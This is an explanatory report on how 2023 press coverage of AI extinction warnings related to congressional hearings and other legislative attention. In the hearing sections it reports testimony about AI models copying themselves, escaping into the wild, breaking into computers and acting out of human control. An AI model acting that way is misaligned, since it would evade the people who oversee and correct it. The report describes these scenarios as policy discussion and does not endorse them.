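# News coverage of AI extinction warnings and legislative attention in 2023

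## What does it mean for news coverage to set a legislature's agenda?

On 16 May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal chaired a Senate hearing on artificial intelligence where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

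For some months before that morning, well-known AI researchers and company heads had been telling the press that advanced AI could wipe out humanity or do it comparable, permanent damage. Hearings, bills and executive actions on AI multiplied in the same year. The question is whether news coverage of these extinction warnings caused any of that activity in Washington, London and Brussels, and whether it changed what lawmakers did next. A legislature can spend a lot of time on a subject, in hearings, speeches, bills and committee reports, without passing anything, so legislative attention, measured by that time and text, has to be explained separately from the passage of laws.

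### Agenda-setting and framing

Agenda-setting is influence over which subjects people or institutions treat as important, not over what they conclude about them. The American scholars Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw first tested the idea during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked 100 registered but undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most, regardless of what the candidates were talking about, and found that the answers matched the priorities in the news. They published the result in 1972. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) summarises it much as most textbooks do, saying that the news influenced which subjects people thought about far more than the positions they took on them.

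A match between news coverage and public concern in one town in one autumn does not show which influenced the other, since editors may print what readers already worry about. Later Swedish research, which Bruinsma and colleagues cite, followed opinion over time and found that subjects with heavy coverage became more important to the public, while subjects with little coverage showed no such effect. Others argue that no common agenda forms now because audiences pick outlets that suit interests they already have.

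McCombs and Shaw studied voters rather than legislators. Coverage can influence legislators through worried constituents, or directly, because members and their staff also read the papers. Lawmakers also influence coverage, and some of the AI coverage in 2023 was about them. British research describes politicians and the media as shaping each other's priorities, and a Senate hearing with a famous witness can produce headlines as readily as it responds to them.

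Framing means presenting a subject so that some causes, dangers and remedies stand out over others. Agenda-setting research moved towards framing when scholars began to study which features of an issue the news made prominent, as well as how prominent the issue was (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004). According to Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, three frames dominated American debate about AI before 2020. The first emphasised economic growth, and its supporters wanted research money and training. The second emphasised bias, rights and accountability, and its supporters leaned towards stricter regulation. The third, which had support in both parties, emphasised a contest with China. Extinction is a further frame, and it suggests its own remedies, such as halting development or licensing the most powerful systems.

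In his exchange with Altman, Blumenthal accepted the subject but changed the frame. The hearing's opening remarks dwelt on the exploitation of personal data, disinformation and inequality, according to *Transcript*, the rush transcript that Hendrix (2023) published the same day. These are present harms, meaning damage that AI systems already cause or plainly enable. So coverage of an extinction warning could put AI on a committee's calendar, and the committee could still write a bill about a present harm such as deepfakes.

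### Problems, proposals and politics

The most widely used account of how subjects reach a government's agenda comes from a 1984 book by the political scientist John Kingdon. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, reports that the book has been cited more than 30,000 times. Kingdon described three streams that run more or less independently. The problem stream contains conditions that people have come to think government should fix. The policy stream contains proposals that officials, academics and lobbyists draft and refine, sometimes long before anybody wants them. The political stream contains elections, party control, interest groups and the public mood. Occasionally a crisis or a change of government opens what Kingdon called a policy window, a short period when an energetic advocate can attach a finished proposal to a newly urgent problem while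 the politicians in charge are willing to listen.

*From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reports disaster researcher Thomas Birkland's finding that the opportunity a dramatic event creates for policy change depends on existing public interest, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to use the moment. Extinction warnings had such groups behind them, but the causes and harms they described were much less clear, because there had been no accident to investigate and experts disagreed about how the catastrophe would happen, or whether it would.

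Kingdon developed his model to explain agendas, and Howlett (2016) cautions against simply applying it to later decisions. Signé describes one way to adapt it, which is to split the process into two stages. Advocates first join a problem to a proposal, then have to win a separate contest among parties, committees and anyone else with a veto. The second stage looked hard in Washington in 2023, when Democrats held the Senate and Republicans held the House.

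If Kingdon was right, the warnings of 2023 should have led to binding action only where a detailed proposal already existed and the people in power wanted it. The European Union had been negotiating a draft AI law since 2021, while Congress had no general AI bill close to passage. The prediction should be stated before looking at any bills, because Kingdon's scheme is easy to fit to events afterwards. DeLeo and colleagues quote a review of the field which found that scholars use the same terms without sharing definitions, and it is easy to identify a policy window after a law has passed.

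### Long quiet and sudden bursts

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, also political scientists, wanted to explain a different puzzle, that most policy hardly changes for years and then changes suddenly. Their explanation, which Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) set out in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, rests on the scarcity of attention. Congress as a whole and the president can deal with very few subjects at a time, so a government can handle thousands at once only by leaving each to a small community of specialists, who adjust policy in small steps. Baumgartner and Jones use the term "policy monopoly" when one interest dominates such a community and a reassuring public image protects it.

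Civilian nuclear power in the United States is one of their cases. Specialists kept control of it while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. The specialists' monopoly began to collapse after opponents raised images of danger and environmental damage. In such a collapse, each new participant draws in others, so a modest change in circumstances can produce a very large change in attention. The public eventually loses interest, but any new agencies and rules remain.

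Extinction warnings set an image of danger against an image of progress in much the same way. On this account, congressional attention to AI in 2023 should have jumped instead of climbing steadily, and should have spread to committees that had not taken up the subject before. Baumgartner and colleagues concede that their theory cannot predict when attention to a particular issue will surge.

They also concede that reform often fails after an issue reaches the top of the agenda, although they regard getting there as a precondition for major change. A year with much discussion and little legislation would therefore be consistent with their view.

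### What each kind of action costs and binds

Politicians can respond to a newly prominent subject at very different prices. In the American system the main options compare as follows.

| Action | What it costs a politician | What it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Some hours of members' time and staff preparation; no vote on policy | Nobody |
| Bill | Staff drafting; no colleague need agree | Nobody, unless it becomes law |
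| Committee report | Agreement by a committee majority on a written text | Nobody, though agencies and courts may consult it when they interpret a law |
| Law | Floor time, recorded votes and concessions in both chambers, and normally a president's signature | Everyone it covers, until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down |
| Voluntary commitment | Negotiation between the White House and companies; no vote | The companies' reputations, with no new legal duty |
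| Executive order | A president's signature, agency work, and the risk of lawsuits or reversal by a successor | Federal agencies, and private firms only through powers Congress has already granted |

Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) treat a hearing as both a product of attention and a way of passing information around Congress. A count of hearings is therefore a good measure of what interests lawmakers but a poor measure of policy. Each hearing takes a small but real amount of time that lawmakers could spend on other work. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), the official record of the May hearing, lists nine senators of the subcommittee as present at ten on a Tuesday morning.

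An essay by Jones, Heather Larsen-Price and John Wilkerson in the 2006 collection shows how much the difficulty of an action matters. For roughly the second half of the twentieth century, they compared what Americans told Gallup was the country's most important problem with what the government did about each subject. Averaged across subjects, the correlation was 0.32 for hearings and 0.30 for bills, but only 0.13 for laws and 0.14 for executive orders, where 1 means that two series rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means no relation. Over about the same period, members of Congress introduced some 379,000 bills and Congress enacted some 17,000 laws, or about one law for every 22 bills.

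Hearings were still more than symbolic. On energy, economics, health and the environment, a path from public concern through hearings to laws accounted for most of the link between concern and lawmaking. For science and technology, the correlation between public concern and hearings was zero. The essay suggests that policymakers are freer to follow other influences on subjects the public ranks low. Those influences could include experts, companies or the press. The study did not test news coverage as a cause, so it cannot show how much influence the press had.

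Hearings and bills in 2023 are weak evidence that extinction warnings changed policy, because almost any burst of attention would produce some. A law, or an executive order with deadlines for agencies, would be harder to explain by attention alone.

### Where things stood before the warnings

Congress was paying growing attention to AI well before 2023. The AI Index (2021), Stanford University's yearly statistical report on the field, used a Bloomberg Government keyword search of the Congress that sat from January 2019 to January 2021. The search found 173 pieces of legislation that focused on AI or contained language about it, 70 committee reports, and 243 reports from the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members. The total was more than three times the previous Congress's.

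The figure of 173 overstates the number of AI bills, because a keyword search also catches long spending bills with only one paragraph on AI. The growth is more useful than the total. Attention tripled in two years without any wave of extinction warnings like that of 2023, so a rise in 2023 has to be compared with the existing upward trend.

Schiff collected 1,477 messages about AI that members of Congress posted on Twitter from 2017 to 2019, and found the innovation frame in 417, the ethics frame in 413 and competition with other countries in 187. An "AI safety" frame gained ground only later. Policy proposals had a similar emphasis. When the AI Index sorted the AI policy papers that 42 think tanks, advocacy groups and firms published in 2019 and 2020, the leading topics were innovation, international affairs and security, and industry and regulation. None of the seventeen topics was catastrophic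 risk. That partly reflects how the Index drew up its list, but it suggests that advocates had few, if any, finished bills on extinction to draw on in early 2023.

### Two causes at once

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free public chatbot, in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, issued a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included prominent researchers and company heads.

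The warnings and the products arrived together, so a rise in attention after both does not show which caused it. They were also connected, since the pause letter used GPT-4 as its benchmark. A senator who tried ChatGPT in January, read about the letter in March and attended a hearing in May had two reasons to be there and might not have known which mattered more. The pause letter could have prompted the hearing where Altman testified, but the extinction statement could not, because it came two weeks later.

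Baumgartner and Jones had the same difficulty identifying a cause when they studied crime. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named it the country's most important problem, and congressional hearings on it all rose at once. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Even with decades of data on all three series, Baumgartner and colleagues judge it impossible to say which was the primary cause. Statistical studies can show which series moved first, but Schiff warns that such methods may only "nod towards causation in a limited fashion".

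The words lawmakers used are better evidence of the coverage's influence than the number of times they met. ChatGPT alone gave senators ample reason to talk about fraud, cheating in schools and lost jobs, but much less reason to talk about human extinction, which committees seldom discuss unless someone has already raised it.

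## Which extinction warnings reached the news in 2023, and how were they presented?

Reporters mentioned human extinction from AI many times in 2023, but the warnings they covered did not all predict the same thing. The best-known open letter of the spring never used the word "extinction", and its four opening questions covered propaganda and lost jobs as much as the loss of human control.

### The warnings in order

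Newspapers had carried warnings about AI's threat to humanity before 2023. For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched the Nexis news database on 8 June 2023 for articles about AI that contained the phrase "existential risk". She found more than 2,000 English-language articles since 2005 and about 200 in British newspapers, the earliest from 2007. The British total is small for sixteen years, but the search would have missed articles that used other wording, such as "wipe out humanity". In 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking and three colleagues argued in the Independent that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake. By 2015 Elon Musk was calling AI the "biggest existential threat".

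In a February 2023 cover story, Time magazine used almost those words about AI systems that learn to improve themselves. On 1 March, *Overwhelmed By All The Generative AI Headlines?* (2023), a column on the technology site Techdirt, mocked the passage and complained that people who exaggerate what AI can do also create false fears about it. The pause letter came out three weeks later.

Sam Altman gave ABC News a television interview in mid-March, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. ABC's 16 March headline quoted him as being "a little bit scared of this". The dangers he described were mainly disinformation and cyberattacks, which are already happening or close to it.

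The Future of Life Institute dated its letter 22 March, but the press reported it a week later. Fortune (2023) ran its story on 29 March, leading with Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among more than 1,100 signatories, and the New York Times and the Guardian covered the letter the same day. Anything a legislature did between 22 and 28 March therefore cannot be a response to news of the letter. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Quebec research institute that the Turing Award winner founded, also gives 29 March as the day he signed. The Future of Life Institute (2023) later explained that someone had shared the embargoed text on social media too early and that pranksters had added false names to the list. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

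The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) first asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with "propaganda and untruth" and whether to automate away all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones". It then asked whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. The last two questions make the letter an extinction warning, because they describe a permanent catastrophe on the scale of extinction. The letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop. Its other requests, for new regulators, watermarks on synthetic media, independent audits and legal liability for harm, would make sense even to someone who had never worried about extinction.

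On 29 March Time also published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 and had long warned about superhuman AI. Yudkowsky had declined to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. He argued that if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, the most likely result was the death of everyone on Earth. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt and governments willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. The article was the plainest extinction warning of the spring, and a reporter soon raised it at a White House briefing. However, it was presented as one man's opinion, while the pause letter had been reported as news about a large group of experts.

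In mid-April, Musk told Tucker Carlson on Fox News that AI could destroy civilisation and announced a plan for his own chatbot. The Independent put both in one headline, "Elon Musk to launch 'TruthGPT' after warning of danger of 'annihilation'". Roe and Perkins (2023) collected it for *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, a study of British coverage. Also in April, the Financial Times ran an essay by the investor Ian Hogarth, who wrote that "God-like AI" could make the human race obsolete or destroy it. Hogarth later chaired the British government's AI taskforce.

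Geoffrey Hinton changed the coverage because he had no product to sell and had done much of the founding research. He shares a Turing Award with Bengio for work on neural networks, the technique behind systems such as ChatGPT. In March, while still at Google, he had told CBS it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. On 1 May the New York Times reported that he had left the company to speak freely about the dangers. He told the paper that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. He also worried about fake images and text, and about jobs. Television interviews followed, including one with CNN on 2 May, and British papers had the story by then. Hinton had not signed the pause letter, because he thought China would carry on if American researchers stopped. In October he told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he could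 see no path that guaranteed safety.

The extinction statement of 30 May was deliberately much shorter than the pause letter. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because more people could agree to it. The 22-word statement ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and contains no call to stop anything. Altman had complained in April that the pause letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign the new statement without giving anything up, and did. More than 100 professors of AI also signed, including Hinton and Bengio, as did Representative Ted Lieu of California.

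The Center for AI Safety warned of more dangers than its one-sentence statement suggests. According to a BBC summary that Nerlich quotes, these included AI-designed chemical weapons, misinformation, the concentration of power in a few hands, and people growing dependent on machines. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, told reporters that societies could manage several risks at once, but few headlines mentioned this.

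### How one statement became several stories

On 30 May every newsroom had the same one-sentence statement and list of signatories, so their headlines differed mostly because of editors' choices. The New York Times used "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn". The Verge, a technology site, used "Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against 'risk of extinction' in 22-word statement". On 2 June the Atlantic ran an article headlined "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy".

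The Verge put the scientists first, so a reader would take the statement as expert alarm. The Times headline attributed it to businesspeople, without explaining why they would say this about their own products. The Atlantic's headline suggested that the companies were using a distant danger to draw attention away from something else. Critics argued at the time that the firms gained if the public believed their systems were far more powerful than they were, and that firms that helped write the rules could write them to suit themselves. The list of signatories gives this suspicion some support, but the suspicion does not explain why Hinton, who had just quit his job, signed, or why the professors who made up much of the list did.

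Other coverage presented the warnings as a dispute between camps. The Guardian reported at the end of March that the pause letter "sparks controversy", and the Wall Street Journal reported that "Even Tech Leaders Can't Agree" on AI's threat to humanity. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on bias, and others did object to the letter, saying that it amplified a "futuristic, dystopian sci-fi scenario" at the expense of problems AI was already causing. Yet the first work in the letter's notes is one that Gebru co-wrote on the dangers of large language models. The institute cited it next to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as if the two supported the same case.

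Hinton's interviews show how much a warning could change as news outlets repeated it. The Times headline of 1 May described him leaving Google and warning of "Danger Ahead". Another outlet's headline, one of several alarming examples that the Columbia Journalism Review compiled that month, described the "Godfather of AI" warning that the technology could kill people and that nobody might be able to stop it. In the same Review article, Nick Diakopoulos, who studies journalism and computing at Northwestern University, called the result "the Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI". Some headlines referred to films directly. *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, by the media researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt in Freethink, quotes one about evil robots rising up "Like the Terminator". British tabloids had been calling Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk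 the centre for Terminator studies since 2012.

Comparisons with nuclear weapons were more sober and at least as common. The Washington Post's headline on the extinction statement described the danger as "on par with nukes", a comparison the signatories had made themselves. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research that found the same comparison, or one with climate change, in all three newspapers studied.

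How the warning is presented can affect how lawmakers respond. Those who see it as expert alarm have a reason to license or halt the most powerful systems, while those who see it as self-interest have a reason to distrust any rule that OpenAI asks for. If it is presented as a dispute among experts, lawmakers have a good reason to hold another hearing.

Weiss-Blatt argues that reporters missed a different interest, rarely mentioning the rationalist and effective altruist movements, two overlapping communities that promoted the idea of AI catastrophe, or the wealthy donors who paid for much of the work. This is a fair criticism of many short news reports, but it concerns who organised the warnings and is little help in judging whether they were right.

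### What the content studies counted

Hand-picked headlines can illustrate almost any account of the coverage. Several teams have counted articles instead, though none set out to measure coverage of extinction warnings in 2023.

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, studied 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, published from six months before ChatGPT's release to six months after. They used software to label the kind of situation described in each sentence about AI. A sentence about artists warning against AI images, for instance, was labelled a "warning" with a speaker and a topic. Two readers also classified samples of the sentences by hand. After the release, coverage rose tenfold, sentences about AI referred to danger more often, and experts and political leaders featured more. Ryazanov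 and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused the change in tone, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of its release from that of the warnings that followed within months.

In a smaller study, Roe and Perkins themselves read 671 British headlines about AI from 1 January to 30 May 2023 and sorted them by theme. The monthly total rose from 38 in January to 195 in May. The largest theme, with 248 headlines or 37%, was "impending danger". This theme also covers economic disruption, so 37% is not the share of headlines about extinction. One of the three examples they give is "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk". Another 26% of the headlines explained what a product was or did, and 11% reported mistakes or misuse.

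Roe and Perkins stopped collecting articles on the day of the extinction statement, and Ryazanov and colleagues stopped a day later, so neither study could capture more than the first reports of it. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), by Xian, Li and colleagues, covers news up to 18 November 2023. It sorts 24,827 articles from 703 outlets into ten topics, which include business, education, and regulation and security, but not extinction.

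The closest thing to a measurement comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from outlets in 27 countries, dated January 2022 to October 2024. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarise every harm each article reported. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 summaries by hand, and the model sorted the rest using the same categories. In all, 16,312 articles reported at least one harm.

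| Type of risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, deception, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, bias, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual, hateful or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
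| Environmental | Energy and water use, mining | 1.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can report several harms. Articles on societal risks outnumber those on existential risks by seven to one. About 1,180 articles cover existential risks, less than 3% of all the AI articles the team collected.

The 7% figure is approximate. Allaham and colleagues kept only those categories in which the model found at least 70% of the examples that human coders had identified, so it may have missed many existential articles. The model also put about 15% of the summaries in the hand-coded sample into a clearly wrong category. A bigger problem is that the figure is an average over 34 months. Warnings were most frequent in the spring of 2023, and the share in May or June of that year could have been several times higher than 7%. Neither Allaham and colleagues nor the other studies give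 a separate figure for 2023. Horvathova noted the same gap in a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, writing that research on AI in the media had not looked specifically at existential risk.

Differences between regions were modest. Existential risks appeared in 9.0% of the European articles that reported harms and 6.7% of the North American ones, and the share was lowest in Africa. Worldwide, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks slightly more often than left-leaning outlets, in 9.1% of such articles compared with 6.8%. The share reached 23.1% among right-leaning outlets in Oceania, but the sample included very few of these outlets.

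*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, covers six countries and looks more closely at American politics. It uses an existing list of risks that puts extinction in the same category as ordinary unreliability, and a fifth of the American articles fell into that category. Within it, right-leaning outlets concentrated on mass harm and the loss of human control, while left-leaning outlets wrote about systems that lacked judgement or had weak safeguards. Right-leaning outlets supplied only about 6% of the American articles, so the contrast rests on a few hundred articles. Roe and Perkins found few differences between left and right in Britain. None of this suggests that extinction was a partisan subject in the press in 2023, in the way that complaints about "woke" chatbots were.

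### Did the coverage offer only utopia or doom?

Felix Simon, a media researcher at Oxford, told the Columbia Journalism Review that early coverage of a new technology tends to split between predictions of an apocalypse and promises of "all kinds of utopias". Weiss-Blatt goes further, arguing that the public got a false choice between AI that saves everyone and AI that kills everyone, with doom far more prominent. Her evidence includes Roe and Perkins's finding that only 13% of headlines were positive.

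The rest of Roe and Perkins's figures do not fit the complaint. If every "impending danger" headline counts as doom and every positive one as utopia, together they make up half of the total. Even that overstates the share, since the positive headlines include one about a woman who had ChatGPT write a complaint to an airline. The other half consists of explanations, reports of errors, journalists' experiments, jokes and a few headlines that fit no category. Allaham and colleagues reported finding little sign of the press giving in to doomsday rhetoric. The Columbia Journalism Review also credited reporters with work on bias, misinformation and regulation.

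Xian and colleagues found that articles about generative AI were mostly neutral to positive in tone, but less positive about regulation and security. This is weaker evidence against the complaint than it seems, because about one in eight of the articles they collected came from PR Newswire or Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases, and these are rarely gloomy. A calm report of an extinction warning could also be scored as neutral.

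A stronger objection to counting articles is that it gives a cover story the same weight as a short item on an inside page. Time's cover in June 2023 read "The End of Humanity". Weiss-Blatt reports that a Guardian writer's piece on worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as his piece on best cases, and that Hogarth's essay was the most-read story on the Financial Times site the day it appeared. Both claims come from the writers themselves, one of whom later deleted his. If they are right, extinction had a larger share of readers' attention than of published articles.

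The three collections also contain few articles from the newspapers that congressional staff are most likely to read. Ryazanov and colleagues left out the New York Times and the Washington Post because both charge for access. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly for the same reason. Xian and colleagues collected nearly 25,000 articles, of which 128 came from the New York Times.

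## Did the warnings enter congressional hearings?

Congress was holding hearings on AI before the pause letter came out. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records one held on 8 March, two weeks before the letter's date. Any influence the letter had on later hearings should therefore appear in what members and witnesses said.

### Altman's worst fear

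The Senate Judiciary subcommittee's hearing on 16 May opened with remarks on data, disinformation and inequality that ChatGPT had written. Software trained on Blumenthal's floor speeches read them in a copy of his voice. Blumenthal himself then wondered what would have happened if the program had praised Vladimir Putin. He called the prospect "more than a little scary" and said he had taken the word "scary" from Altman. He was probably referring to Altman's ABC interview in March.

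Blumenthal went on to quote a remark about humanity's existence that Altman had written on his blog in 2015, so the coverage in 2023 can at most have brought it back into circulation. Blumenthal suggested that the threat was unemployment and then asked Altman to describe his biggest nightmare. Altman and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, both talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI industry, then said he doubted that Altman's worst fear was employment, and pointed out that Altman had never said what it was.

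Altman replied that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He did not mention extinction, though he signed the extinction statement two weeks later. No senator asked him to be more specific. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, then asked about elections.

John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, made the plainest reference to everyone dying. He asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might rush to regulate it anyway, and that "a berserk wing of the artificial intelligence community" could use it "to kill all of us". He then asked each witness for two or three rules. Kennedy was worried about people misusing AI, on purpose or by accident, while the pause letter had warned of machines that people could not control.

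Montgomery wanted companies to disclose their training data and how their models performed, and Congress to define the riskiest uses. Marcus proposed a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs, an agency that could recall products, and money for safety research. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models, independent audits, and tests that a model must pass before release. One of his examples was a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild".

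IBM and OpenAI disagreed about what the law should regulate. Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as hiring or elections, and did not think a new agency was necessary. That approach suits present harms, which usually arise from how people use a system. Altman wanted rules for the most powerful models. When Mazie Hirono of Hawaii doubted that a licensing scheme could cover so much, he said the licences were meant for artificial general intelligence (AGI), not for what existing models could do. AGI means systems that match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Altman's main proposal therefore depended on a future danger that he had described only vaguely.

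The senators spent most of the almost three-hour session on subjects other than extinction. Amy Klobuchar had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about queues at a Minnesota polling place, and the tweet sent voters to an invented address. Marsha Blackburn asked how country musicians would be paid if AI imitated them. Other members asked about children's safety, languages other than English and the power of a few large companies. Several regretted that Congress had failed to regulate social media. Towards the end, Hawley listed AI's dangers as lost jobs, invaded privacy, manipulated behaviour and opinions, and damaged elections. Marcus remarked that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman thought it right to spend most of the time on current risks, but wanted time for later ones too.

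### What happened to the pause

Hawley also asked whether the signatories of the pause letter were right. Marcus, who had signed it, said he took the letter "spiritually, not literally". He cared more about holding back the release of untested systems to 100 million people than about stopping research. Altman said OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4 and had no plans to start within six months, but he opposed a pause of fixed length. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical.

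Blumenthal said that foreign adversaries would not stop and that a pause would be "sticking our head in the sand". Cory Booker of New Jersey said that no enforcement body existed. "Nobody's pausing," he said, and Marcus agreed. He had signed the pause letter to call attention to how serious the problems were.

Within eight weeks of the letter, its main request had no support among the senators who discussed it, and the one signatory on the panel did not defend it. The letter's lesser requests had much more support. In his opening statement, Blumenthal called for independent testing and legal liability, and several senators wanted a new regulator. Those ideas did not depend on the letter. Peter Welch of Vermont had introduced a bill for a digital regulator the year before, when the main concern was social media.

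### The House looks at competition

On 22 June, just over three weeks after the extinction statement, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology held a hearing titled "Artificial Intelligence: Advancing Innovation Towards the National Interest". The witnesses were a venture capitalist, the head of the open-source AI company Hugging Face, a specialist in responsible AI, the director of a Georgetown University technology centre, and Jason Matheny, the president of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Matheny had published a paper called "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction" in 2007. He titled his testimony "Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence". The hearing's title and witnesses fit the older frames of growth and competition with China better than the frame of the extinction statement.

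### Blumenthal changes his vocabulary

Blumenthal's subcommittee met again on 25 July, and this time the chairman raised extinction himself. He began by reporting how people had reacted to the May hearing. In Connecticut and elsewhere they kept telling him that AI was "scary". However much he talked about cures for disease, he said, "what rivets their attention is the science fiction image" of a machine out of control that might copy itself or create a pandemic. He told the witnesses that their written testimony reinforced those nightmares, and that they and many other experts had warned of dangers as great as human extinction. (In the transcript that Hendrix published, the phrase appears as "human extension", so a keyword search would miss it.)

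Blumenthal's account of public alarm is consistent with news coverage reaching legislators through worried constituents. But he also said that the cloned voice he played in May had frightened many people and added to the fears he was hearing about, so some of that alarm was a response to his own hearing.

All three witnesses had signed the extinction statement, the pause letter or both. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, divided the risks into short, medium and long term, and placed the possibility that autonomous models "might threaten humanity" in the long term. He spent his opening statement on the medium term, because he thought that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out large biological attacks. Yoshua Bengio warned about losing control of superhuman AI, which he thought might be a few years or a few decades away. He later estimated that good regulation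 could make a rogue AI perhaps a hundred times less likely. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, recalled Alan Turing's 1951 warning that machines would eventually take control. He compared humanity's response to sending an out-of-office reply to an email from approaching aliens.

Their proposals were more specific than those made in May. Bengio asked for licences and for secure, internationally supervised laboratories to study defences against rogue AI. Russell wanted a compulsory "kill switch" for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself, and wanted systems that broke the rules taken off the market. Amodei wanted outside testers and government experts to examine new models before release.

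Blumenthal proposed an agency that would write rules and research countermeasures to "autonomous, out of control scenarios." In his second round of questions, he imagined a superhuman AI deciding on its own to create a virus, block Joe Biden's re-election or poison Washington's water supply. Ten weeks earlier, he had taken Altman's remark to be about jobs. He now described the danger in the terms of an extinction warning, although he still counted job losses among the worst nightmares.

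The rest of the hearing was much more like the one in May. Blumenthal's first question was about the 2024 election. Hawley asked how much of Anthropic Google owned, what would happen to the chip supply if China invaded Taiwan, and why workers in Kenya had earned $1.46 to $3.74 an hour screening disturbing material for ChatGPT. His idea of a dystopia was two or three corporations controlling AI. Klobuchar asked about faked candidates and telephone scams, and Blackburn returned to musicians and privacy.

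Blumenthal mentioned the pause only in passing, while agreeing with Hawley that American workers should do the industry's work. He said some experts had called for a pause, but "I don't think it's gonna happen". He compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers. Bengio and Russell, two of the pause letter's best-known signatories, were sitting in front of him, and neither disputed his prediction.

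Only four senators spoke in July, compared with thirteen in May, so the session with the most discussion of extinction had a small audience of lawmakers. Many members were flying back to Washington that day, which may explain much of the difference. *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, praised the discussion of existential risk and reprinted quotations on global security. The group acknowledged that privacy, misinformation and jobs also came up, but the quotations alone would mislead a reader about how the senators spent the afternoon.

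### September

The Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on 12 September titled "Legislating on Artificial Intelligence". Blumenthal and Hawley had just published a framework for a bill, and the witnesses came largely to comment on it. They were Brad Smith, president of Microsoft, William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. None of them had played a leading part in the warnings.

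Dally dismissed the fear of losing control, telling senators that uncontrollable general intelligence was science fiction. Blumenthal had said the opposite in July. *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, published by his office, quotes him as saying "The future is not science fiction or fantasy". Hartzog worried that Congress would settle for half-measures such as transparency rules and statements of ethical principle. By September the subcommittee was mainly debating what a law should contain, and the witnesses most worried about extinction were no longer testifying.

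### Three ideas the senators shared with the industry

Leach (2026) studied these three hearings and three more that the same subcommittee held on journalism, election deepfakes and the testimony of industry insiders in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. The six hearings in 2023 and 2024 produced 15 hours of recorded testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of one to six lines into themes and looked for ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators adopted.

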